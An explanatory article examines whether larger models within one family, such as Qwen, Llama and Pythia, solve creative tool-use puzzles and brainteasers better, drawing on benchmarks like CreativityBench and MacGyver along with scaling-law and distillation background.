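# Model Size and Creative Problem Solving: Do Larger Models of the Same Family Find New Solutions?

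## What counts as creative reasoning, and what is a model family?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers tend to release these models in families, which are sets of versions under one name that share a design and most of their training but differ in size. Comparing models within a family is the main way to isolate the effect of size, because models from different companies differ in many other ways too. For school mathematics or general knowledge, counting right answers is usually enough. Problems where the familiar method fails and the solver has to find another need more than a count, because two models can be right equally often but come up with different solutions.

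### A puzzle with three kinds of answer

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests improvised tool use. In one example, the task is to remove debris from the bottom of a deep swimming pool without a long net. The available objects are a short pool skimmer, a foam pool noodle broken in half, a pair of leaking goggles and some long tongs.

Suppose three people answer. The first would swim down and pick up the debris with the tongs, which works but uses the tongs in the usual way. The second would hold the two halves of the noodle end to end as a pole and drag the debris up the side. This is unusual, but it fails because foam floats and bends. The third would clamp the skimmer's handle in the jaws of the tongs, making one long net out of two tools that are each too short. This works unless the pool is deeper than their combined length, and tongs aren't designed to extend a handle.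 Only the third answer is an example of *creative reasoning*, which here means finding a solution that works and departs from the usual or known approach.

Real answers are less clear-cut, so somebody has to judge them. Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) collected 1,683 everyday problems of this sort in *MacGyver*. They gave their human judges a worked example based on an old psychology puzzle, in which a candle must be fixed to a wall using a paper box, thumbtacks and matches, without wax dripping on the table. Tacking the candle straight to the wall is infeasible. Gluing it there with melted wax and standing the box underneath is feasible but inefficient. Pinning the box to the wall as a shelf for the candle is feasible and efficient. The judges also decided whether an efficient solution required using an object for something it was not made for. They decided that it did for 82% of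 the 1,306 problems they thought solvable. An ordinary solution is good enough for the rest, so a correct answer is not always creative, even in a collection built to provoke invention.

Qian and colleagues distinguish usual from unusual uses of an object by its *affordances*, the actions that its physical properties make possible. A key's normal affordance is opening a lock, but its rigid, sharp tip can also cut open a sealed box. They label uses of the second kind "emergency" affordances, graded from 1 to 5 by how natural and practical they are. A language model, GPT-5.2, labelled some 157,000 affordances, which makes the test large and consistent but also means that its standard for what is ordinary depends partly on a model's output.

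### How a model arrives at an answer

A model's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it. The computer combines them with the input text through many multiplications and additions to calculate the output. A model's size is its number of parameters, so an 8B model has eight billion.

Training begins with text prediction. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a *base model*. It can continue almost any text, but it may well respond to a question with more questions, because it has not been trained to follow instructions.

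That comes with *post-training*, the training after text prediction that teaches the model to follow instructions, suit human preferences or reason at length. Developers typically first train the model on examples of good responses, then adjust it towards responses that people, or a scoring program standing in for them, rate more highly. Some of the examples may come from a stronger model. Training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs is called *distillation*. Post-training also encourages many models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. For the pool puzzle, that might be a list of the objects, their lengths and materials, and what each could do.

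When someone uses the model, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. This is called *sampling*, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. If the model gives one word a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20% at temperature 1, the probabilities become about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2. Temperature changes the outputs without changing the model's parameters, so a comparison between two sizes has to state the temperature as well.

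### Two families

Much of the research on model size uses models whose parameters anyone can download. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes one such family, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It comes in seven sizes (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters), though comparisons often leave out the smallest. Each size has a base version and a post-trained version. Alibaba trained the base models to predict text using 18 trillion tokens of data. Post-training used more than a million example responses, then two stages of reinforcement learning, which used prepared pairs of outputs or the model's own outputs to signal which responses were better or worse.

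Even within this family, larger models differ from smaller ones in several ways. A model processes text in a series of layers. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers and the 3B model has 36, so the 7B model's additional parameters come from wider layers. The 14B, 32B and 72B models have wider layers and also more of them, with 48, 64 and 80 respectively. The models from 7B up can also take in four times as much text at once as the smaller ones.

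Meta's Llama 3.1 has only three sizes: 8B, 70B and 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports about 15 trillion tokens of training text, and each size again has a base and a post-trained version. The largest model is about fifty times the size of the smallest, a range similar to that from Qwen2.5 1.5B to 72B, but with one model in between instead of four. With only three points, it is easy to miss a curve that rises and then flattens.

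Models in the same family can also differ in training. Meta used its 405B model to improve the two smaller ones. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the family's smallest model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and most of the others on 7 trillion.

### What makes an idea creative

Psychologists mostly agree that a creative idea is both new and useful, or at least appropriate to the task. The pool answers show why both parts are needed, and *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) shows what happens when a test drops the second. The paper examines a popular exercise that asks for ten nouns as unlike one another as possible and scores the average distance in meaning between them. No family of language models, at any temperature, beat nouns that a computer picked at random from a dictionary database. The exercise therefore rewards randomness in software,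 though it may still measure something worthwhile in people, who cannot easily pick words at random.

One remedy is to score novelty and usefulness separately and multiply the scores, as Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) do in *Combinatorial Creativity*. An idea that scores zero on either measure then scores zero overall. Both measures are graded, which suits creativity better than a yes-or-no judgment.

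Another distinction, which goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, is between *divergent* creativity, which is producing new or varied candidates, and *convergent* creativity, which is meeting the demands of the task. Tian and colleagues based a prompt on this distinction. The model first lists what every object could be used for, then rules out the useless objects and writes a plan. In the pool puzzle, thinking of the tongs as a handle is divergent, and noticing that foam floats is convergent. A model could be good at either without the other.

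Margaret Boden (2010), in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, describes three routes to a new idea. *Combinatorial* creativity (Boden's own word is "combinational") joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system. The skimmer held in the tongs is another example. *Exploratory* creativity searches for unused options within given rules. Chess has more of these than anyone will ever play, while noughts and crosses has none left. Schapiro and colleagues give the example of move 37, a legal move that the program AlphaGo played in the very old board game Go. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules themselves, so that something previously unthinkable becomes possible. Schapiro and colleagues' example of this is Einstein's relativity.

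Researchers disagree about whether a language model can manage the transformational kind. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) argued in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* that the training methods then in use ruled it out, because they teach a model to follow the patterns of existing text. Boden (2009) held in *Computer Models of Creativity* that AI can model all three kinds, and Boden's later essay points to "evolutionary" programs, which make random changes to their own rules and keep the best results. The two positions are compatible, because evolutionary programs are not language models. Either way, a test with a fixed scoring rule suits the combinatorial and exploratory kinds far better, because an idea that overturns the rules may look like a wrong answer to whoever wrote them.

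This leaves open to whom an idea must be new. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. A schoolchild who rediscovers a theorem has had the first kind of idea. Even this kind is hard to establish for a language model, because its training text may contain the idea. Researchers therefore usually use a measure they can check, and here *novelty* means how far an output differs from a stated set of known or standard outputs. The result depends on the set, since almost any output looks original when compared with a short list of standard solutions.

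### Counting answers that are right, new or varied

The usual measure of correctness is *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Its companion *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

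pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. Averaged over many problems, pass@k estimates *coverage*, the share of a set of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. The gap between one attempt and many can be wide. On 164 programming problems, OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

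Neither number measures whether the correct answers resemble each other. *Diversity* is how much a model's repeated answers to one prompt differ from each other. For example, suppose three imaginary models each answer the pool puzzle ten times, and the list of standard solutions has only one entry, swimming down with the tongs.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers | Swim down with the tongs, every time | Ten different plans; only the swim and the clamped skimmer work | Clamp the skimmer in the tongs, every time |
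| Working answers | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| pass@1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| pass@5 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| Different plans | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Working answers not on the standard list | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Model A is accurate, but its answers lack variety. Model B is much less accurate, but its answers are varied and include a creative one, which A's do not. Pass@1 alone would not show this. Novelty and diversity can also differ, since model C's answers are all new relative to the list but identical to each other. B's perfect diversity score is misleading because eight of its ten plans fail. It is fairer to count the different plans that work, which gives A one, B two and C one.

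Temperature complicates these comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had a single attempt and at 0.8 when it had a hundred, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. But a higher temperature does not reliably produce new ideas. In the noun exercise, Nakajima and colleagues found that scores rose with temperature for some model families and fell for others.

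### Three questions about size

People who ask whether larger models are more creative may mean any of three things. The simplest is whether the larger model solves more problems, which we can measure by comparing pass@1 on the same problems. We usually expect that it does. When larger models do worse than smaller ones, researchers call this *inverse scaling*.

Whether the larger model solves problems *differently* is a separate question. If A were the small model in a family and C the large one, their pass@1 would be the same even though every answer had changed. A larger model may also score higher only because it finds the standard solution more reliably. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the working answers for novelty and diversity.

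A larger model might also solve a problem that the smaller one never could. An ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones is called an *emergent ability*, and researchers disagree about how many reported cases are real. It is hard to establish by sampling that a model could never find a solution. Suppose a small model proposes the clamped skimmer once in a hundred attempts on average. The chance that it never does so is about 90% in ten attempts and still 37% in a hundred. That chance drops below 5% only after about three hundred attempts.

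## How far can the effect of size be separated from that of the family?

Comparing sizes within one family removes many of the differences between companies' models, such as the quality of the training text or the number of worked puzzles used in post-training. Those differences can matter a lot. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters but perform very differently on creative coding. But models that share a family name can also differ in more than size.

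### What extra parameters do to prediction

A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next, and it falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and training text. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give a common formula for this, known as a *scaling law*:

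L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b by training several models and fitting a curve. If a were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term and would not change the other two.

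If two models of different sizes train on the same amount of the same text, subtracting one loss from the other cancels E and the third term, leaving only the effect of N. If the smaller model trained on less text, the difference mixes the effect of size with the effect of the amount of text. The subtraction also fails between families, because the constants depend on how the developer trained the models.

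Loss is an average over ordinary text, so a model's ability to think of an unusual use for a pair of tongs hardly affects it. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence of creative reasoning.

The same two quantities give an estimate of training *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is about 6ND. For each token, making the prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

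### The Llama 3.1 case

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, a fact sheet published with the model, lists more than 15 trillion training tokens for each of the three sizes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a more exact figure, 15.6 trillion, for the largest. The layer counts and learning rates below come from *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

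| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | about 15 trillion | about 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1,900 | about 210 | about 39 |
| Compute, estimated as 6ND | 7.2 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Training time (chip hours) | 1.46 million | 7.0 million | 30.84 million |
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 126 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |

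The estimate for the 405B model matches Meta's reported figure. The 70B model took about nine times as much compute as the 8B model but only about five times as many chip hours, so chip hours are a poor substitute for 6ND.

Comparing these two models shows what extra parameters add when the amount of text is fixed, but not whether adding parameters is the best use of compute. With the compute used for the 70B model, Meta could have trained the 8B model on about 130 trillion tokens, and results from this family don't show how creative that model would be. Meta trained both smaller models for much longer than would give the lowest loss for the compute spent, which makes them unusually strong for their size.

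The same training can also help one size more than another. In a trial, Meta added practice problems from two mathematics collections near the end of text-prediction training. The 8B model's scores on the matching test problems rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, while the 405B model's barely changed. Meta kept such practice problems out of the released models' training, but the gap between two sizes evidently depends on training data as well as size.

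### How developers make the different sizes

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family built for comparing models of different sizes. Its eight sizes range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers trained every model on about 300 billion tokens of the same text in the same order, putting consistency ahead of getting the best performance from each size.

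Even these models differ in more than size. The smallest was trained with a learning rate about eight times that of the largest, and the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. It is also unclear how to count parameters. Most of the smallest model's 70 million are in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, so 19 million remain for everything else. Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding these tables from the count, which makes the largest model about 600 times the size of the smallest instead of about 170 times.

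Partway through training, the Pythia models with 2.8B parameters or more began to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training text. The smaller models largely lacked this pattern, and differences in training data cannot explain that, because all the models were trained on the same text. Some of a larger model's advantage may therefore come from making better use of familiar material rather than finding something new. However, the Pythia models are weak by current standards. They were trained on about a fiftieth as much text as Llama 3.1, and they are base models, so they are of little use for hard puzzles.

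Commercial families are stronger but less tidy:

| Family | Sizes | Training text | What smaller models took from larger ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | about 300 billion tokens each | nothing |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | about 15 trillion each | help from the 405B model in post-training |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | up to 9 trillion | distillation from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B during text prediction |
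| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2, 8 and 13 trillion | distillation of the 2B and 9B models during text prediction |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | distillation of every size from a larger model |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | 18 trillion | for every size, some text written by larger Qwen2 models |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 235B | about 36 trillion | distillation of the smaller models in post-training |
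| DeepSeek R1 distilled | 1.5B to 70B | that of the Qwen or Llama model each started from | about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1 |

Llama 3.2 shows how closely a small model can be connected to larger ones. According to Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card, the company made the models by *pruning*, or cutting parts out of, a larger network. It then trained them to match the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B gave to possible next tokens. The small model was therefore trained on the probabilities the larger models gave to tokens other than the one that actually came next, including some unusual ones.

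If a distilled 3B model suggests clamping the skimmer in the tongs, it may have found the idea itself or picked it up from the larger model's outputs, and we can't tell which from its answer alone. Distillation also tends to narrow the gap between sizes, so finding no gap doesn't show that size is unimportant. A gap that remains despite distillation is better evidence that size matters, unless the small model was also trained on much less text, as the small models in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 were.

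The R1 models are the hardest to treat as a family. DeepSeek made them by training four Qwen models and two Llama models to imitate R1, and the two smallest Qwen models were already specialised for mathematics. The R1 models' puzzle scores therefore depend on each model's size, the model it was made from and how well it imitates R1.

### When one model has two sizes

Another complication is that two of the Qwen3 models, including the largest, are *mixture-of-experts* models. An ordinary, or *dense*, model uses nearly all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a small part of the network selects a few of them for each token. The model's *total* parameters are all those it contains, and its *active* parameters are those it uses for one token.

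The largest Qwen3 model has 235B total parameters, of which 22B are active, while the largest dense Qwen3 model has 32B, all active. The first is about seven times larger by total parameters but about a third smaller by active parameters, so a ranking by size depends on which count we use. Total parameters limit how much a model can store, while active parameters largely determine the work per token and are the ones to count in 6ND. The simplest solution is to compare dense models only with each other. This is easy with Llama 3.1 because all three sizes are dense, a design Meta chose partly to keep training stable.

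### Separating family and size statistically

Another approach is to collect the scores of many families and estimate both effects at once. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, did this for 30 families and twelve standard tests. They assumed that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and knowledge, determine the scores, and that each skill follows this pattern:

skill = family's starting level + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D)

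Each family has its own starting level, which captures everything particular to the developer, such as the quality of the training text, but the values of b are the same for every family. With the amount of text fixed, a graph of skill against log N would therefore show a parallel line for each family, at different heights. Maia Polo and colleagues also treat the base and post-trained versions of a model as separate families, since post-training can greatly change a skill without changing the model's size.

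In their results, reasoning depended mainly on size and only slightly on the amount of training text. Cai and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, later fitted a similar formula to 285 models and separated mathematics from logic and language puzzles. The coefficient for training text was larger than the one for size in mathematics (0.77 against 0.43) but smaller in the puzzles (0.45 against 0.66). "Reasoning" may therefore be too broad a category for a claim about size, and creative puzzles could follow either pattern. None of the twelve tests measures novelty or diversity.

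Cai and colleagues also compared ways of predicting a model's scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from compute alone were wrong by 0.142 on average. Adding the family reduced the error to 0.048. This suggests that a model's family provides a lot of information beyond its compute, but the exact improvement is uncertain because the paper describes the tested models' families as excluded from the data used for fitting, and a family's starting level is hard to estimate without any of its members. Knowing the family helped greatly with logic puzzles but not at all with competition mathematics.

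The assumption of parallel lines is the weak point in both studies. It is there for a practical reason, because separate slopes would often rest on only three to five models per family. Cai and colleagues had fewer than two models per family on average. But Meta's results for two successive versions of Llama, released three months apart, suggest that slopes do change. These are scores for the post-trained models, in per cent:

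| | 8B | 70B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Llama 3 | 60.4 | 81.7 | 21.3 |
| Programming, Llama 3.1 | 72.6 | 80.5 | 7.9 |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 | 29.1 | 51.0 | 21.9 |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 | 51.9 | 68.0 | 16.1 |

The measured effect of size differed greatly between April and July 2024. The newer 8B model did about as well in mathematics as the older 70B model, and the gap between the two sizes in programming shrank by more than half. Post-training, including the help from the 405B model, probably accounts for much of this, since the base models' scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed between versions.

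### How much the choice of model matters for ideas

For creative work specifically, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured how much results depend on the model, the prompt and chance. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each. That gave 12,000 responses. A scoring program rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response, a measure that psychologists call *fluency*. They then divided the variation in scores into parts:

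| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Wording of the prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | about 11% |
| Repeated responses to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The choice of model matters most for both measures, but this doesn't isolate the effect of size, or even of family, because each model also comes with its own training, post-training, default temperature set by the company and any hidden instructions. No family appears at two sizes, and most of the proprietary models have no published size.

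Comparing models across families makes it easy to attribute differences to size that may have other causes. The version of Qwen3 235B trained to reason at length scored 3.4% higher for originality and produced 38% fewer ideas than the version without that training, although both are the same size. When another prompt told the models that they were the most creative person on the planet, Llama 3.3 70B improved only slightly. Haase and colleagues attribute this to its being a smaller model, but Gemma 3 27B, which is less than half its size, improved far more.

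That prompt also tripled the variation between models compared with the plain version. Grok 4.1 ranked first with that prompt but as low as eleventh with others. The difference between two sizes of one family could likewise depend heavily on the prompt.

### A checklist for reading these studies

- How many sizes are there, and how did the developer make them? Two sizes give a difference but no curve, and even three can hide a plateau. It also matters whether the small models had less text or learned from the large ones, and whether the count is of total or active parameters.
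- Are the models base or post-trained? Mixing them confuses size with post-training. If only post-trained models appear, the result applies to the developer's whole process at each size.
- What was the temperature? A single setting may suit one size better than another, so the best studies try several for each size. Company defaults show what users get, but they may differ between models.
- How many responses did each model give to each prompt, and how many prompts were there? Haase and colleagues found that average originality settles fairly quickly, but recommend at least 50 responses for measuring the spread or the rare, exceptional ideas. Those rare ideas are often the ones of interest.
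- Are there error bars? On a set of 164 programming problems, such as the one in the Llama comparison, a score near 80% has a margin of about six percentage points either way. The remaining gap of 7.9 points between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B could then be partly luck, although comparing the two models problem by problem would give a sharper answer.
- Who or what judged the answers? A program that runs code can check whether it works, but originality needs a person or another model. In the bottle study, longer ideas tended to get higher originality scores (a correlation of 0.35). The ranking of models largely survived a correction for length, but a study without such a correction may reward a larger model for writing more.

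## Do larger models solve more puzzles and tool problems that need an insight?

An *insight* is an idea that changes how a solver sees a problem and often makes the remaining steps routine. In the candle puzzle, the insight is that the box can serve as a shelf. Larger models in a family usually solve more such puzzles, but the gain ranges from nothing to more than fivefold, depending on the task and the model sizes. A higher score is weak evidence of insight, because a solver can reach some answers by trying every possibility and others by recalling something familiar.

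### Llama 2 and everyday problems

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested the three sizes of Llama 2, an older Meta family, on their *MacGyver* problems. GPT-4 had written these in three rounds, starting with a simple problem, then adding details such as an object's size or material to rule out the easy solution, and finally adding objects that were probably useless. Some of the finished problems have no solution, and the right answer to those is an explanation of why the task is impossible.

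Each model gave one answer to each of 323 problems, at temperature 0.7. Three people then sorted each answer into one of six categories. When they disagreed about a plan for a solvable problem, the researchers kept the harshest verdict, since a judge who hadn't thought of a better solution might call a clumsy one efficient. These are the results, in per cent:

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
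| Workable and efficient plan | 8.9 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| Workable but less efficient plan | 18.1 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| Unsolvable problem, correctly explained | 8.5 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| **All correct answers** | **35.5** | **42.0** | **41.2** |
| Partly wrong | 6.9 | 12.1 | 14.0 |
| Mostly or entirely wrong | 27.0 | 32.3 | 27.2 |
| Wrong about whether the problem is solvable | 30.6 | 13.6 | 17.6 |

The total rose by 6.5 points from 7B to 13B but did not rise from 13B to 70B. With 323 problems, each total has a margin of error of about five points either way, so even the 6.5-point rise could be partly luck.

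Most of that first step came from attempting more problems. The 7B model often declared solvable problems impossible, while the two larger models attempted more of them and produced more workable plans, but also more bad ones. If we leave out the two rows about solvability, 44% of the 7B model's answers were workable, against 47% for 13B and 46% for 70B. Tian and colleagues concluded that scale alone did little for creative problem solving beyond helping the models recognise which problems they could solve. That conclusion is fair for these three models. They had room to improve, since GPT-4 got 62.4% on the same problems and a randomly chosen person's answer was correct 65.1% of the time.

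The six categories don't record whether a workable plan used anything in an unusual way, so the table measures problem solving more directly than creativity.

### From the object to the part

Tian and colleagues also examined 200 infeasible plans from GPT-4. The most common fault, at 42%, was using a tool in a way its shape or material did not allow, such as stapling tape onto broken glasses. *CreativityBench* focuses on this skill of inferring an object's possible uses from its properties.

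Qian and colleagues describe 3,816 household objects by listing their parts, each part's attributes, and the uses, or affordances, that those attributes allow. For example, the attributes of a lens in a pair of glasses include being rigid, fragile and made of glass. These attributes allow a normal affordance, focusing light, and an emergency one, cutting tape or paper with a broken piece. Each affordance has three conditions: what the user must do first (break the lens), what the surroundings must provide (nothing), and what the other object must be like (no harder than glass). The researchers rate this emergency use only 2 out of 5 because few people would ruin their glasses to cut tape.

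For each task, GPT-5.2 started with an affordance, such as dabbing moisture onto a surface, and came up with a situation that called for it, such as a small stain on a jacket with no wet cloth nearby. It then compared the intended part with the object's other parts and with the parts of other objects. It discarded the intended answer if another part of the same object did the job better, and it kept out of the scene any other object with a part that would work as well or better. This produced 14,280 tasks, each with 3, 6, 9 or 12 other objects present. Some tasks don't need an unusual idea because the answer is an object's normal use.

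In each task, Qian and colleagues gave ten models a situation and the attributes of every part of every object, and asked them to name an object, a part and a way of using it. On average, the models chose the right object in 51.5% of tasks, but both the right object and the right part in only 19.1%. Random guessing would find the right object about 14% of the time and the right part about 2%.

This drop comes only from having to name the part. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, separately rated the mechanism (how the part would be used) whenever the object and part were right. The average rating for overall correctness was 3.0 out of 5, so even models that chose the right part often described its use poorly.

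| Model | Right object | Right object and part | Right part, if the object was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 52.8% | 18.8% | 36% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.4% | 24.8% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 41% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 47% |
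| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 39% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.6% | 20.9% | 40% |

### Do the gains level off?

Qian and colleagues conclude that performance quickly levels off as models grow. This can be tested properly only with the Qwen3 models, because OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of theirs. GPT-5.2 is also a later version than GPT-5 Mini and Nano, so comparing them mixes the effects of size and newer training.

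The 14B Qwen3 model is 3.5 times the size of the 4B model, while the 32B model is only 2.3 times the size of the 14B model, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second step. But the gain per doubling in size also shrank. The score for naming both object and part rose by 3.3 points per doubling from 4B to 14B and by 0.9 points per doubling from 14B to 32B. With so many tasks, the total gain of about one point from 14B to 32B is still slightly more than chance would usually produce.

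Three sizes are too few to establish a plateau, and the scores are less stable than expected for so many tasks. When Qian and colleagues repeated the basic test on a tenth of the tasks, the 4B model scored 15.1% instead of 18.8%, a change more than three times as large as the gain from 14B to 32B. Scores on this subset still rose much more from 4B to 14B (24.4%) than from 14B to 32B (24.9%). Distillation may also have narrowed the gap between the sizes.

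The answer key may also limit the scores. Ten people with scientific or technical backgrounds tried 100 of the tasks and named the intended object and part only 14.6% of the time, less often than most of the models. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the burden of reading long lists of attributes, which is plausible, since people normally look at a tool instead of reading about it. But GPT-5.2 wrote the tasks and checked the intended answers, and it chose those answers only 18.2% of the time when it took the test. The check compared the intended part with one rival at a time, which evidently doesn't guarantee that the part will stand out when a solver sees all the options together.

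Some evidence supports the answer key. After seeing the intended answers, the human participants rated them 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness. The AI judge preferred them to the models' wrong choices more than 95% of the time, although the researchers had also shown it the arguments for the intended answers. Many of the models' choices were therefore probably worse than the intended answers, but some workable ideas may have scored zero. The results support a slowdown in improvement between Qwen3 14B and 32B on this test, but they are much weaker evidence that creative tool use in general stops improving with size.

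Qwen3 32B also found the intended part more often than any GPT-5 model did, 25.9% of the time against 18.2% for GPT-5.2. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that finding an unusual use is a different skill from general reasoning. When it chose the correct part, GPT-5.2 was better at explaining what to do with it, averaging 3.9 out of 5 for correctness against 2.6 for Qwen3 32B. The two models were rated on different tasks, since each succeeded on a different set, but the gap is large.

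### Rare uses, prompts and exploration

Familiarity had the clearest effect in *CreativityBench*, which grouped similar affordances and treated a large group as a sign of a common use. Models did worst on uses from groups of two to four and better on those from larger groups. Nearly all the models also did worse on emergency uses that GPT-5.2 had rated 1 or 2 for practicality than on those rated 3 to 5. People's scores depended less on either measure. If a larger model improves mainly on common substitutions, its score can rise without much improvement on surprising uses.

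Asking for a chain of thought made little difference to Qwen3. The prompt told the models to analyse the task, work through the attributes and then choose. With this prompt, scores in the smaller sample went from 15.1% to 15.4% for the 4B model, from 24.4% to 23.9% for 14B and from 24.9% to 25.9% for 32B. Qian and colleagues describe the gains as limited across all the models. But Llama 3 70B rose from 19.5% to 23.0% and Ministral 3 14B from 19.3% to 23.2%. Both gains are larger than Qwen3's from 14B to 32B.

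Raising the temperature did not make up for a model's smaller size. It generally lowered the Qwen3 models' scores and slightly raised GPT-5.2's. The smaller models began to name objects or parts that were not in the scene, so their answers became more varied but not more useful.

Another version of the test resembles an escape room, where the player has to look around before acting. The model began without the objects' descriptions and had to request them one at a time. Every model did much worse:

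| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right object and part | 5.6% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Average number of turns | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Inspected the right object before a completely wrong answer | 16.4% | 15.3% | 10.2% |

The larger models committed to an answer sooner, and when they were completely wrong, they had usually never looked at the right object. But taking more turns isn't enough by itself. GPT-5 Nano averaged 8.6 turns and scored 3.9%, while GPT-5.2 averaged 2.6 turns and scored 8.3%.

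### Brainteasers with one right answer

Puzzles with a definite answer avoid some of the arguments about which tool is best. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) started with the 250 mathematics puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that users of the website Braingle had rated hardest. Students from a mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 in mathematics and 236 in logic. Many require little specialised knowledge. In one, the solver must find a five-letter word whose first letter is twice its fifth, whose third is a twentieth of its first, and whose second and fourth are each a fifth of its third. The insight is to treat the letters as Roman numerals, which gives CIVIL.

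The researchers asked seven models to reason step by step and used OpenAI's o3 to compare each final solution with a human one. They checked 20 of o3's verdicts on each model's answers and found no mistakes. The table also includes the rate of brute force, meaning solutions that search through the possibilities:

| Model | Maths solved | Logic solved | Brute force in maths | Brute force in logic |
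|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 17.2% | 4.0% | 36.4% | 22.8% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 41.2% | 22.0% | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 42.4% | 24.4% | 33.6% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.0% | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.8% | 44.6% | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 49.2% | 24.1% | 21.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 79.6% | 68.4% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| Human solutions | – | – | 13.2% | 10.0% |

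The two Qwen models provide the only comparison within a family. The larger one has about nine times as many parameters and solved 2.4 times as many maths puzzles and 5.5 times as many logic puzzles, even though both models had the same teacher, R1. The smaller model specialises in maths, which may explain why it lagged less there. On the 50 hardest maths puzzles the gap was much narrower, with the smaller model solving seven (14%) and the larger solving eleven (22%).

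The Llama model is five times the size of Qwen 14B but scored only one or two points higher. The two models come from different families, so this doesn't show that scores level off as models grow. The maths scores also have a margin of error of about six points either way, which could hide a moderate difference.

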